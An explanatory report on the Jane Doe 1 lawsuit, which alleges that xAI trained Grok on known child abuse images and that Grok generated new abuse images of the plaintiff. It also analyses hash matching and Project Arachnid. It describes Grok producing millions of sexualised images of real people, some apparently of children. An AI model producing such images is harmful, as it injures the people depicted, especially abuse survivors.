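# The allegation that images of Jane Doe 1's abuse were in Grok's training data

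## What is the Jane Doe 1 case about?

*Jane Doe 1 v. X.AI Corp.* is a lawsuit about Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The plaintiff, a survivor of child sexual abuse who is suing under the name Jane Doe 1, alleges that xAI trained Grok on images of her abuse and that Grok generated new abuse images depicting her. She filed the suit on 26 August 2026 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Her allegations remain unproven. News reports from late August and early September 2026 mention no ruling, and neither xAI nor its parent company, SpaceX, responded to reporters' questions about the suit.

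Doe's lawyers accuse xAI of generating abuse images of her and of adding such images to its datasets, according to the Irish Examiner's *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*, a reprint from the Guardian. Either allegation could be true without the other. For example, Grok could have made a picture of Doe without having trained on one. News coverage does not always distinguish the two. The Star's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images*, an article from the news agency AFP, is almost entirely about the generated pictures, while the Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images* (2026) leads with the training allegation.

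### The filing

Doe filed in San Jose, one of the court's seats, and Sarah London of the firm Girard Sharp represents her. Gizmodo's *Grok Not Only Generates Child Porn but Was Also Trained On It* reports that Margaret Mabie of Marsh Law Firm does too. The case number, 5:26-cv-09016, comes from a weaker source, Hetzscholdt's *Doe v. xAI* (2026), a commentary whose text ChatGPT wrote, citing the court-records service PacerMonitor. The number is consistent with the Daily Journal's account, since the leading 5 is the code for the San Jose division. According to the same commentary, the docket held only initial filings on 30 August, with Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins assigned and a first case-management conference due on 25 November. Judges use such conferences to set a timetable, not to decide whether the allegations are true.

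The suit is a proposed class action, meaning that Doe asks to represent other people with similar claims, which a judge must first approve. CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos* describes a lawsuit "from thousands of real victims", but those thousands are the people Doe hopes to represent. Hetzscholdt describes the class as people in the United States whose childhood pictures Grok altered into illegal material. If that is accurate, the class would not include people whose images xAI had only used for training. Doe seeks damages and an order that xAI destroy any illegal material it holds.

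The defendant has gone by several names. X.AI LLC develops Grok, and X Corp. runs the social network X, formerly Twitter. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigated both companies under the country's private-sector privacy law. The resulting report, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), states that they came under one holding company, X.AI Holdings Corp., on 28 March 2025, and that Musk's rocket company SpaceX became the holding company's direct parent on 2 February 2026. Michigan Public (2026) reported that xAI rebranded itself as SpaceXAI in July 2026. This report uses the older name, xAI.

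### Who Jane Doe 1 is

Little information about Doe is public. When she was of preschool age, a man began abusing her to make images for distribution online. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) identified her in the early 2000s, according to The Star, and the images have circulated for about two decades.

Child-protection bodies use the term child sexual abuse material, or CSAM, for images or video of the sexual abuse of children. The term in American statutes is still "child pornography", so that phrase appears in quotations from the complaint. Internet companies in the United States must by law report suspected CSAM to NCMEC, a nonprofit, and police also send it files from their investigations. Child-protection bodies catalogue images and videos of the same victim together as a series. If the authorities have also established who the victim is, she is called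 an identified survivor, and Doe is one.

Because Doe has been identified as a victim, the FBI's Child Exploitation Notification Program still notifies her when images of her surface. Her lawyers write that police submissions to NCMEC have included "hundreds of thousands of files" from her series. That figure probably reflects how widely the images circulate more than how many are in the series, because police submit what they find on each suspect's devices and the same image can be submitted repeatedly.

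The link to a known series of abuse images also matters for the lawsuit. Mabie told the Guardian that in many criminal cases over AI-generated material, nobody can prove that the child pictured is real. She argued that the link proves it in this case. Her side says the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which searches for known abuse images online and asks for their removal, made the link by matching AI-generated images on X to Doe's series. A known series also gives investigators something specific to look for in a company's datasets, which they don't have when the victim is unidentified.

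### Training a model and giving it a picture to edit

The word "used" is confusing in coverage of this case because it can mean either that a company trained a model on an image or that a customer applied the finished model to one. These two processes have little in common technically.

An image model is a very large collection of numbers, which are set during training. The developer gathers a great many pictures, called the training data, usually with text describing each one, and has the model predict a missing or corrupted part of a picture. A program measures how wrong the prediction was and adjusts the numbers slightly so that the next attempt is closer. After enough repetitions, the numbers encode what faces, rooms and fabrics tend to look like. The model would still work if the developer then deleted the training data, because the pictures' influence remains spread through the numbers.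 Individual pictures usually cannot be recovered from those numbers, but a model can sometimes reproduce a particular training image closely, which researchers call memorisation.

Editing happens after training and does not change the model's parameters. A user supplies a picture and an instruction, and the model computes a new picture from the two. The face in the result comes from the uploaded picture. xAI worked on this ability, and the Privacy Commissioner of Canada notes that Grok Imagine, the image model xAI introduced in July 2025, preserved a person's likeness better than its predecessor. So if a stranger uploads a teenager's holiday photograph or a survivor's old abuse images to Grok, the person pictured need not have appeared in its training data.

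What users upload, or what a model produces, can become training data if the company keeps it and trains a later model on it. Doe's lawyers argue that xAI does this with Grok's output. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* leads with this part of the case.

"Grok" also refers to more than one model. Grok began generating images in August 2024 with a model trained by another company. xAI replaced that model in December 2024 with its own, Aurora, and then replaced Aurora with Grok Imagine. An allegation about how xAI trained Grok's image generator must therefore concern Aurora, Grok Imagine or a later model.

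### The winter of 2025–26

Doe's complaint links her case to a few weeks in which Grok produced an enormous number of sexualised pictures of real people. Users had been able to ask Grok's public account on X to edit images since the spring of 2025. On 23 and 24 December, xAI made this much easier by adding an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that on 28 December it learned of sexual images of people who had not consented, and that it began investigating that day. The Grok account posted an apology the same day for an image of two young girls.

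Then, on 31 December, with the misuse already under way, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. In their New York Times report, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images posted by Grok's account between that day and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

X limited image generation by the account to paying users on 8 January. The following week it said the account would no longer put real people into revealing clothing for any user. The restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where results are private unless the user shares them. On 14 January Musk wrote that he knew of no naked images of minors generated by Grok, "Literally zero." He did not address what xAI had trained on. In June the commissioner concluded that xAI and X had still not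 shown that their new safeguards were effective. The companies disputed the findings and said that CSAM has no place on their platforms. In September, Hutchinson (2026) wrote in *X continues to host CSAM content* that the Canadian Centre had found Grok was still generating banned content.

Doe's lawyers cite an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, of how many sexualised images Grok posted. The center's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) puts the total at about 3 million in eleven days, including some 23,000 of children. Its researchers drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January and sorted the sample with the help of AI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the sample contained 12,995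 sexualised images, of which 101 appeared to show children. Each sampled image represents about 231 posted ones, so multiplying up gives 3,002,712 and 23,338.

Those last two numbers look more precise than they are because they were calculated by multiplication. The sample contained only 101 images of children, so chance alone could move the estimate by about a fifth in either direction. Hetzscholdt's commentary quotes a somewhat wider range from the Center's methodology, roughly 17,000 to 30,000. Errors in judging a person's age from a picture add to this uncertainty.

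The Center's researchers also used a broad definition, counting an image as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. A picture of a child in swimwear would qualify, and many such pictures would not meet a legal definition of CSAM. The 23,000 figure is therefore an estimate of sexualised images of apparent children, not a count of illegal ones. Gizmodo's statement that children made up "a bulk" of the victims is also inconsistent with the sample, in which they account for fewer than one in a hundred sexualised images.

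Other counts from the same weeks differed, mostly because the researchers were looking for different things. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to find women and the other to judge whether the picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. Their deliberately cautious estimate was 1.8 million sexual images of women, or 41 percent of the images posted. They made no estimate for children. AI Forensics, whose work the Canadian commissioner cites, examined over 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January and found that about 2 percent showed people who looked 18 or younger. That figure includes images that were not sexualised.

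The totals all count images that Grok posted, many of them edited from photographs users had pointed it to. A high total is not evidence of what xAI's training data contained, so the disagreement over totals has limited bearing on Doe's case. The episode does show that Grok could make sexualised images of real people, including children, and that a great many people asked it to.

### The other Jane Doe 1

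Another suit against xAI in the same federal district also has a plaintiff called Jane Doe 1. Three Tennessee teenagers filed it in March 2026 through the firms Lieff Cabraser and Baehr-Jones Law. According to Lieff Cabraser (2026), someone used xAI's image generator to turn ordinary photographs of the three into CSAM. In the August case, the alleged starting material was already CSAM, and known to the police, before Grok existed.

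The March suit now includes a training claim too, which makes the two even easier to confuse. In July the lawyers added two plaintiffs and a new defendant, Stability AI, which releases image models for anyone to download. Lieff Cabraser alleges that those models were trained on CSAM and then used as the basis for other companies' "nudify" apps. The plaintiffs' complaint about xAI instead concerns what Grok generated and how xAI dealt with a police investigation.

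In a lawsuit separate from both cases, women are suing xAI over sexual deepfakes of themselves. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a federal judge in California refused in September 2026 to pause the proposed class action or move it to Texas.

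## What does the complaint say about Grok's training data?

The complaint alleges that a dataset xAI used contained known images of Doe's abuse. It also alleges that xAI treats public posts on X and Grok's own output as training material, so abusive pictures can feed into later versions of the model. Unlike the first claim, which asserts that something happened, the second is mostly an argument from company policy about what could happen. Many news reports combined the two claims, which made it sound as if Doe's lawyers had explained how her pictures got into Grok, but the published accounts contain no such explanation.

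Hetzscholdt's commentary links to a copy of the complaint hosted by the technology site Ars Technica. The quotations from the complaint below all appeared in press reports.

### Known images in a dataset

Hetzscholdt's commentary gives the most precise paraphrase of the dataset claim: "her long-established hashed imagery was also part of a dataset used by xAI". ChatGPT wrote that sentence, so it needs support from elsewhere, and two news reports agree with it in substance. The Daily Journal reports that the suit accuses xAI of using CSAM in Grok's training data. According to Tech Times UK's *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (2026), the complaint alleges that images of Doe's childhood abuse were in the data behind Grok's image and video tools. None of the three qualifies the claim with "may" or "likely".

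A "hashed" image is one whose file has been used to compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint that lets investigators recognise the file without looking at it. Child-protection bodies keep lists of hashes for abuse images they have verified. CyberScoop quotes the complaint as saying that Doe's material has "well known hash-values", but this does not by itself show that anyone compared those values with xAI's dataset and found a match.

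The allegation may only describe the images as ones that the authorities have catalogued, without claiming that anyone found a match in the training data. A match would be evidence that the images were in the dataset, within the limits of the matching method. The existence of the hashes shows only that Doe's images have been catalogued.

The phrase "a dataset used by xAI" is also vague. It could mean a public collection scraped from the web, a collection xAI assembled itself, or xAI's store of posts from X. If it means the posts, the dataset claim may rest on the same company policies as the recycling claim, and what seem to be two arguments about training would be one. A file can also be in a dataset without a model having learned from it, because developers usually filter a raw collection before training and use some datasets only for testing. The Daily Journal and Tech Times UK both describe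 the allegation as being about training, so Doe's lawyers probably mean a dataset used for training.

### Public posts and Grok's own pictures

The complaint's other argument is based on xAI's own rules. According to Gizmodo, the lawyers say those rules make anything posted publicly on X and anything Grok generates "training-eligible". Eligibility means only that xAI has given itself permission to train on the material. For a particular abusive picture to influence Grok, xAI would also have to copy it into a training set, fail to filter it out, and train a model on that set. The published policy doesn't show whether any of those steps took place.

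In a commentary, Hetzscholdt notes that X's stated policy is that public posts and Grok results "may be shared" with xAI for training. He concludes that Doe's images could therefore have been used in training, but that the policies do not establish that they were.

Two kinds of image could have reached Grok's training data by this route. Users might have posted copies of the old abuse images on X, in which case xAI could have trained on a record of Doe's actual abuse. Or the images might be ones that Grok made of her, in which case xAI would have trained on synthetic images. Either would be serious, but only the old images would support a headline like the Daily Journal's, which says that xAI trained Grok on Doe's "childhood abuse images".

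CyberScoop reports that, according to the lawsuit, Grok's terms treat anything posted on X as training material. The article adds that the model therefore probably ingested any CSAM posted there over the past year. It isn't clear whether the lawyers or the reporter drew that inference, but either way it assumes that xAI did not remove the material first.

Another problem is that Grok's own pictures of Doe can't explain how it was able to make the first one, because a model can't learn from a picture that doesn't exist yet. That first picture could at most have affected a later version of Grok. Doe's old images, if they were in the original training data, might help to explain it.

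### "If such material entered training"

The complaint's most quoted passage on training, printed by Gizmodo, is conditional. The lawyers first argue that the harm continues for as long as Grok can generate this kind of content, even if individual images are taken down. They then write that "If such material entered training, its influence likely will persist". They say it would contribute to future abusive outputs and could cause survivors' likenesses to be reproduced repeatedly.

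The conditional sentence is much weaker than the dataset claim. xAI could disprove the dataset claim by showing that none of its datasets ever held an image of Doe. That would not disprove the conditional sentence, which only describes what would "likely" follow from training on such material.

The lawyers assert in one place that Jane Doe 1's images were in a dataset but write "if" in another, probably because "such material" refers to something else. The preceding sentence is about content Grok generates and posts disappearing from public view, so the "if" most naturally applies to Grok's output. On that reading, the complaint is consistent, because it asserts that old images were in a dataset and raises the possibility that new ones followed. A less charitable reading is that the lawyers don't know whether any CSAM entered training and hedged where they were arguing most carefully. The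 quoted sentences fit the first reading better but don't exclude the second.

The passage also serves to argue that removing pictures from X is not enough. Tech Times UK explains that it can be technically difficult to remove one example's influence from a model after training, so the influence can remain after the file is gone.

The destruction order that Doe seeks does not quite match this argument. Gizmodo reports that it would cover both public Grok-generated pictures and those xAI could use for training, but deleting them would not change a model already trained on them. Neither Gizmodo nor AFP mentions a demand that xAI retrain or delete Grok. Tech Times UK reports that Doe also wants an order to stop xAI from generating such material, and xAI might have to change the model, or at least its filters, to comply.

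### Claims about where pictures of Doe turned up

The complaint makes other allegations that are mostly not about training, although they sound as if they are. CyberScoop quotes one, that "CSAM depicting Plaintiff has been found on xAI". The complaint attributes these finds to investigative reporting, takedown requests and criminal cases.

Because xAI is a company, it is unclear whether "on xAI" means the social network X, the Grok app or xAI's computers in general. The methods listed suggest X or Grok. Journalists and child-protection groups search what is publicly visible, and police examine suspects' devices and accounts. None of them would normally see a training set. Hetzscholdt's commentary also takes "on xAI" to refer to AI-generated pictures that the Canadian Centre found.

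There is little dispute that CSAM turns up among xAI's users. Tech Times UK reports that xAI, in a lawsuit of its own, said it had made more than 73,000 reports to NCMEC in 2026, resulting in at least 244 arrests. Such a report can concern something a user uploaded or asked Grok to make, in which case the file would have been on xAI's systems but not necessarily in its training data.

The complaint also alleges that Grok generated abuse images of Doe. As quoted in the Irish Examiner, it says Grok did so "Using real images of Plaintiff and class members". That wording could describe a user giving Grok an old picture to alter at least as well as it describes training. AFP's paraphrase in The Star, that Grok "drew on that material", is just as ambiguous. The same article says the complaint accuses xAI of designing Grok to alter real photographs of identifiable people, which suggests that the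 allegation is about editing.

The generated pictures would be stronger evidence about Grok's training data if Grok had produced a recognisable likeness of Doe without being given an image of her. The press accounts do not describe how the pictures were made, so they do not show whether this happened.

### The lawyers' press release

Doe's lawyers were less cautious in their press release. Gizmodo quotes Sarah London accusing xAI of "knowingly training its models on images of the horrific abuse she suffered". London makes the same accusation about the abuse images of every other survivor in the proposed class.

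The claim that xAI knowingly trained Grok on CSAM goes considerably further than the claim that the training data contained it. A company that trains on billions of pictures from the web could take in CSAM without realising it, and the published paraphrases of the dataset claim do not mention what xAI knew. Law360's summary of the suit does report an allegation that xAI "knowingly" allows Grok to create sexual images without consent, but that allegation concerns what Grok produces, not what was in its training data.

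Taken literally, London's remark about every other survivor goes further than the class definition supports. As Hetzscholdt's commentary describes the class, it would include someone whose school photograph Grok altered into illegal material, and there may be no earlier abuse images of that person for xAI to train on. London may have meant only class members whose abuse was already on record, as Doe's was.

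The other quoted lawyer, Margaret Mabie, doesn't mention training. She says that possessing, producing and distributing CSAM are crimes and that "xAI did all three". xAI would have possessed CSAM if it had a dataset containing Doe's images, but also if it kept the pictures Grok made, so her accusation could hold even if xAI had never trained on an image of Doe.

Federal court rules require lawyers to have some factual basis for what they file, or to say that they expect to find one, but no such rule covers press releases. Where the complaint and the press release differ, the complaint's wording is the better guide to what Doe's side is prepared to defend in court.

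### How the news reports differ

Journalists working from the same complaint described its training claim differently. The table shows how six accounts describe the training and what, if anything, they say the hashes identified.

| Account | What it reports about training | What it ties the hashes to |
|---|---|---|
| CyberScoop | xAI trained Grok's "nudify" ability on real abuse images and videos | Deepfakes made with Grok and spread on X |
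| Irish Examiner (from the Guardian) | xAI took CSAM of Doe into its datasets after new images appeared publicly | AI-generated images on X |
| Gizmodo | CSAM of Doe helped train Grok, and Grok's output went back in automatically | No mention of hashes |
| Tech Times UK | Images of her abuse were in the data behind Grok's image and video tools, and output could go back in | No mention of hashes |
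| The Star (from AFP) | No explicit training claim | No mention of hashes |
| Hetzscholdt | Her images were in a dataset xAI used, and output could go back in | Her known images, including those allegedly in the dataset |

The most important disagreement is over hashes. Of the news reports in the table, only those from CyberScoop and the Irish Examiner mention them, and both connect them to images Grok made. The Irish Examiner, citing Doe's attorneys, reports that the Canadian Centre matched her series to AI-generated images on X. Hetzscholdt writes in a commentary that hashed images were in the dataset, but does not describe anyone finding them there and treats the Canadian Centre's discovery of generated images as a separate matter.

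The one match reported so far was most likely between Doe's series and pictures circulating on X. Such a match is evidence for the claim that Grok generated images of her, although it needs some explaining, because a newly generated picture would not normally have the same hash as an old one. It is not proof that someone had looked inside xAI's training data and recognised her.

The reports also differ on the order of events. In Gizmodo's account, training on images of Doe came first and led Grok to create more of them. In the Irish Examiner's, new images appeared in public first and xAI then added CSAM of her to its datasets. Both could have happened, as they would in the cycle that the Daily Journal describes. But the Irish Examiner's version implies much less about the original model. It would be true even if xAI had never held any of the old images and had only collected pictures that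 Grok had made of her.

News reports also differ in how certain they make the recycling sound. Tech Times UK writes that Grok's output "could" return to training. The Daily Journal reports an allegation that xAI used Grok's images as additional training material, "potentially" creating a cycle. Law360's summary describes xAI as "actually" recycling them. Gizmodo goes furthest, saying that every piece of CSAM Grok posted was automatically fed back into the chatbot. But Gizmodo then quotes a passage from the complaint in which the sentence about material entering training begins with "If", so Tech Times UK's "could" is closer to the quoted text.

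Gizmodo calls the suit the first to accuse xAI of training its models on CSAM that the models themselves produced, though its article also reports that old images of Doe helped train Grok. Tech Times UK makes a broader but more cautious claim, that this appears to be the first publicly reported suit to allege that xAI trained Grok on any CSAM.

AFP's article does not explicitly state that Grok was trained on images of Doe's abuse. The lawsuit it describes is coherent without that claim, since much of Doe's case does not depend on what was in the training data.

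### Missing particulars

For an allegation this grave, the published accounts contain very little detail. CyberScoop, Gizmodo, Tech Times UK and the Guardian and AFP reports all lack the following:

- The name of the dataset. If it were a public collection, a body with legal authority to handle CSAM could check it against known hashes without xAI's help. None of the five reports mentions LAION-5B, a public dataset in which researchers found CSAM in 2023, and that discovery would be relevant to Doe only if xAI had used LAION-5B or something derived from it.
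- The model version. Tech Times UK's reference to video tools suggests Grok Imagine, but xAI has released more than one image model, and each could have had different training data.
- The date of the training. This would show whether Doe's images were in the data before Grok made pictures of her or could only have arrived afterwards.
- The number of files. A single overlooked image in a collection of billions would be a different failure from the inclusion of much of a series that the authorities have tracked for two decades.
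- How xAI obtained the images. It could have scraped them from the web, taken them from posts on X, kept them from users' uploads or received them from a supplier, and different safeguards would have failed in each case.
- Who saw a match, if anyone did. The Canadian Centre reportedly identified generated images, but no person or organisation appears in these reports as having found Doe's original images in xAI's data.

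Doe's lawyers may have good reasons for some of these gaps. Only xAI and its suppliers are likely to know exactly what Grok trained on, and a plaintiff has to file her suit before she can demand a company's internal records. If an employee had seen the images, the lawyers might also want to protect that person. The sparse detail is therefore not a sign that the claim is false, but it leaves outsiders with nothing to check. Hetzscholdt's commentary calls the training allegation the weaker part of the case "so far" and says it still needs forensic proof. ChatGPT's opinion carries no special authority, but that judgement is fair on the published evidence.

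The most important gap in the complaint is the lack of a witness who found Doe's images in a dataset. Such a witness could identify the dataset and answer most of the other questions. The lawyers may instead have used the pictures Grok made or xAI's policies to infer that Grok was trained on her images, in which case the claim is only as strong as that inference.

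## What can hash matching prove here?

Hash matching could come close to settling whether Doe's images were in an xAI dataset, if someone with the hashes of her images also had access to the dataset. But the only match reported so far involves AI-generated pictures on X.

### Exact and perceptual hashes

A program computes a hash from a file by a fixed method, so the same file always gives the same hash. Methods differ in how much the hash changes when the file changes slightly.

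With cryptographic hashes, such as MD5 and the SHA family, changing one bit of a file changes about half the bits of its hash. Resaving a photograph at slightly lower quality therefore produces a picture that looks the same but has a completely different hash. But a match is extremely reliable. An MD5 hash has 128 bits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ different values. Comparing five billion files with a list of ten million hashes would produce, on average, about 10⁻²² accidental matches, so for practical purposes two ordinary files with the same hash are the same file.

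Perceptual hashes depend on how a picture looks. The best known are Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Facebook's PDQ. PDQ reduces a picture to a coarse grid of averages, converts the grid into 256 numbers that describe the broad patterns of light and dark, and writes a 1 for each number above the median and a 0 for the others. Resizing a photograph barely changes those patterns, so most of the bits stay the same.

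To compare two perceptual hashes, a program counts the positions where they differ. It reports a match if the count, known as the Hamming distance, is no higher than a chosen threshold. Here is an invented example with fingerprints of only 16 bits:

| Picture | Fingerprint | Bits that differ from the known image |
|---|---|---|
| Known image | 1011 0010 1110 0100 | 0 |
| Smaller copy | 1011 0110 1110 0100 | 1 |
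| New picture based on the known image | 1001 0110 1110 0101 | 3 |
| Unrelated picture | 0110 1011 0100 1101 | 9 |

With a threshold of 2, the smaller copy matches but the other two pictures do not, even though one of them was made from the known image. A threshold of 3 would match that one too, but a looser threshold also matches more unrelated pictures that happen to look similar.

PDQ's hashes are 256 bits long. The pkg.go.dev page for one version of the software quotes PDQ's official guidance, which is to treat two hashes as a match if they differ in 31 or fewer bits, or about 12 percent. The guidance also recommends discarding any hash with a quality score of 49 or below. Nearly uniform pictures get low scores because they have too few features to tell them apart.

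Neither type of hash identifies people. Two photographs of the same person in different places and poses would normally have very different PDQ hashes, because their light and dark areas are arranged differently. A perceptual match means that two pictures look alike overall, so it can help identify a person only if somebody already knows who is in one of them.

### False matches

Unrelated photographs can have PDQ hashes that are closer together than chance would suggest, because many photographs share a layout, such as a figure in the middle against a plain background. If the bits were instead like coin tosses, the hashes of two unrelated pictures would differ in about 128 places, and a distance of 31 would practically never come up.

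Only testing can show how often this causes errors. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (McKeown, 2022) noted that there seemed to be little public evaluation of these systems, and tested several of them, including PDQ, on a million images. The test covered the distances between unrelated pictures, as well as seven kinds of altered copy.

Even a very low error rate produces many false matches in a large enough search. If one in a million unrelated pictures wrongly matched something on a hash list, a search of five billion pictures would turn up 5,000 false matches. A search for one survivor's images might turn up only a few dozen genuine matches, or none. Someone has to look at the matches before anyone can say what the search found.

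A statement that "the hashes matched" is hard to assess without more detail. An exact match needs little further support. A perceptual match at a distance of 2 is more convincing than one at 31, and either is much better evidence once a trained analyst has compared the two pictures. The press accounts of Doe's case do not give the type of hash, the distance or the name of anyone who compared the pictures.

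### How child-protection bodies build their lists

How much a hash match can prove also depends on the list used. NCMEC's staff review the files they receive and add the hashes of those they confirm as CSAM to a list. Companies can then check uploads against that list without holding the images themselves.

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's list is part of Project Arachnid, its search and removal system. The Centre's *Project Arachnid* (2021) explains that the verified fingerprints come mainly from analysts at the Centre and other tiplines, and from Canadian and foreign police. Arachnid's software starts from web addresses reported to the Centre's tipline and from sites known to host CSAM. It computes a fingerprint for each file there and compares it with the list. If it finds a match, it automatically sends a removal request to the site's operator or hosting company, then checks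 the address every 24 hours until the file is gone.

A file that matches no known hash may still be suspect because of the site it was on. An analyst then assesses it, and if the image is confirmed, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection can use its hash to find later copies. Arachnid uses both exact and perceptual hashes, and the perceptual kind can catch, for example, an image with minor modifications, according to the Centre's *A world leader in reducing the availability of child sexual abuse material*.

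Human review is slow. Apolitical, a website for people who work in government, reported that three different analysts have to cross-check each image Arachnid finds. By 1 July 2026 Arachnid had processed more than 176 billion images and flagged over 126 million files for review. The network had 76 analysts in 17 countries, or about one for every 1.7 million flagged files. In 2021 the Centre reported a backlog of 32.8 million files.

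Many abuse images are not on any hash list, so a search that finds no matches cannot show that a dataset is free of them. The lists probably cover Doe's series better than most others, because the authorities have known of it for so long.

The Centre's list also includes material outside the legal definition of CSAM, which the Centre calls "harmful-abusive". Some of this material belongs to a known abuse sequence but might not be illegal when viewed alone. If a file in an xAI dataset matched such an image from Doe's series, the match would support her claim that xAI had collected part of the series, but it might not show that xAI possessed CSAM. Anyone reporting a match would need to say which category the image was in.

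A match can be traced to Doe only because the authorities know who she is. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Project Arachnid Privacy Policy* explains that most people in the images Arachnid handles are unidentified. For most victims, then, a match could show that a dataset contained a known abuse image but not whose rights the company had violated.

### What a match in xAI's data would show

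If analysts found files in an xAI dataset that matched Doe's series and confirmed the matches by eye, there would be little doubt that the dataset contained her images. xAI could still have filtered them out before training, so the dispute would shift to what xAI did with the images.

An investigator would first need access to the training data. The files themselves are best, because the investigator can then compute both exact and perceptual hashes.

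Many scraped datasets, however, contain only links and captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. An authorised body can follow the links and hash whatever it finds, but some links will be dead. A match also shows only what is at the address now, which may differ from what a developer downloaded. This matters less if the dataset's creator recorded a hash next to each link, since an investigator can compare hashes even after the picture has gone. Researchers used hashes in this way, among other methods, when they audited LAION-5B.

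The remaining possibility is that a developer kept only hashes of its training files. If those were cryptographic hashes, a match would be excellent evidence that Doe's image was in the data. The absence of a match would be very weak evidence that it wasn't, because developers routinely resize pictures before training, and a resized copy has a completely different cryptographic hash.

In October 2025 the Canadian Centre announced that it had found abuse images in a dataset used to train AI models, including images of more than 120 victims in Canada and the United States, according to Unpublished's *Dataset used to train AI models contains child sex abuse images* (2025). But nobody has reported that the Centre, NCMEC or the police had access to xAI's data, and without it they could not have checked Doe's hashes against the files.

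xAI could make the comparison itself. The Centre offers companies a free tool, Shield by Project Arachnid, that checks both new uploads and files a company already holds. If xAI had run its training data through a tool like this and kept the results, they would be among the most useful records in the case. They might not all help Doe, however. A log showing that xAI found one of her images and deleted it before training would prove that xAI had collected the image, but would count against the claim that Grok learned from it.

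### The Canadian Centre and the pictures on X

The identification that Doe's side relies on did not involve a dataset. According to the Irish Examiner, her attorneys said the Centre used fingerprints. The Star gives no method. CyberScoop reports that Doe's hash values "have shown up in deepfakes", which presumably means that software computed hashes from the deepfakes and found them close to hashes on a list. The phrase cannot be literally true, because a picture does not contain another picture's hash.

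The Centre does not appear to have said anything publicly about Doe, so the only public account of the match comes second-hand, from one side in a lawsuit. The Centre's silence is no reason to doubt her lawyers, because its privacy policy allows it to publish research results only in aggregate, without personal information, and a survivor's lawyer can request information from it directly.

It is also unclear how the Canadian Centre for Child Protection came across the pictures. The Centre wrote in its 2021 report that Arachnid generally did not reach well-known social media platforms, because they are partly closed to outside software. But it also listed Twitter, now X, among the places where Arachnid or the tipline's analysts had encountered abusive material. Arachnid may have changed since then, someone may have reported the pictures to the tipline, or Doe or her lawyers may have asked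 the Centre to look.

If a file on X had the same cryptographic hash as a file from Doe's series, it would be that old file and not something Grok made, so the lawyers cannot mean an exact match. Only a perceptual hash could connect a generated picture to an older one, and even this usually fails. In Future of Good's *Canadian Centre for Child Protection warns of “growing wave” of online abuse*, Jacques Marcoux, the Centre's director of research and analytics, says that when Arachnid extracts the fingerprint of a recently created image, "we won't have a match", because the fingerprint isn't in the database. If the image looks like CSAM, it goes into a queue for a person to review. Marcoux was describing AI-generated images in general, not the ones of Doe.

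There are several ways to reconcile his explanation with the lawyers' account, and they have different implications for the training claim.

Grok may have made a **near-copy** of one image in the series. This could happen if a user uploaded the old image and asked for a limited change that left most of the composition intact. The new picture's perceptual hash might then fall within the threshold for a match. This explanation fits the lawyers' wording best.

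A near-copy made this way would not be evidence of what was in Grok's training data. If Grok made a near-copy from a written request alone, that would be strong evidence that the original was in the training data, because the model would almost certainly have memorised it. The hashes would look the same in both cases, so only a record of what the user gave Grok could distinguish them.

Future of Good reports that Arachnid cannot distinguish AI-generated images from authentic ones without human review. A person would therefore have had to examine the picture, because the Centre could not have determined from a close match alone whether it was AI-generated or an altered copy of the original.

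An analyst who knew the series may have recognised Doe. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Eight years of Project Arachnid* mentions specialised analysts whose work goes beyond the system's automated functions. An analyst could connect a generated picture to the series even if it did not closely resemble any one image in it.

This explanation is somewhat more favourable to the training claim. One might expect a model that had learned Doe's appearance from many images to produce a picture of her in a new composition. But an uploaded image could also have supplied her likeness, and recognising her would not establish which program made the picture. The IWF (2026), a British charity that works to remove abuse images from the internet, warns that people can train and fine-tune generative models on photographs of real abuse. Unless Grok's own account had posted the picture, the Centre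 would need other evidence that Grok made it.

Recognition is also a matter of judgement, and a generated face can blend several people or resemble a real person by coincidence. The identification would be more reliable if analysts who had looked at the picture separately agreed on it.

The Centre may have combined human review with hash matching. After an analyst recognised one generated picture of Doe, the Centre could have added its hash to the list and used that to find copies elsewhere on X. The claim that the Centre used fingerprints to identify AI-generated images of Doe would then be accurate, but the fingerprints would be those of the generated pictures, and finding more copies of them would add no evidence about Grok's training data.

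Face comparison software can also measure how similar two faces are, regardless of the rest of the picture, and a lawyer or reporter might loosely call those measurements a fingerprint. Little evidence supports this explanation. The Centre's public description of Arachnid mentions hashing and human analysts but not face comparison. If the Centre did use it, a high score would show only that the generated face resembled Doe's. An analyst would still need to confirm the identification, and the likeness could have come from an upload or from training.

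The lawyers or the reporters may also have merged two discoveries. Users could have posted original images from Doe's series on X, where ordinary hash matching would recognise them, while analysts identified the AI-generated images by eye. The complaint's statement that CSAM depicting Doe "has been found on xAI" is broad enough to cover both. If both happened, the original images would be more relevant to the training claim than the AI-generated ones, because xAI allows itself to train on public posts.

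## Could the images have reached training through X or Grok's own outputs?

Images of Doe could have entered xAI's training data in at least four ways: through a web scrape, public posts on X, files that users uploaded to Grok, or images that Grok generated and xAI kept. xAI has confirmed that it trained one model, Grok 4.5, on web images, X images, user data and AI-generated images. But its disclosures do not identify individual images, so they do not show whether any images of Doe were used.

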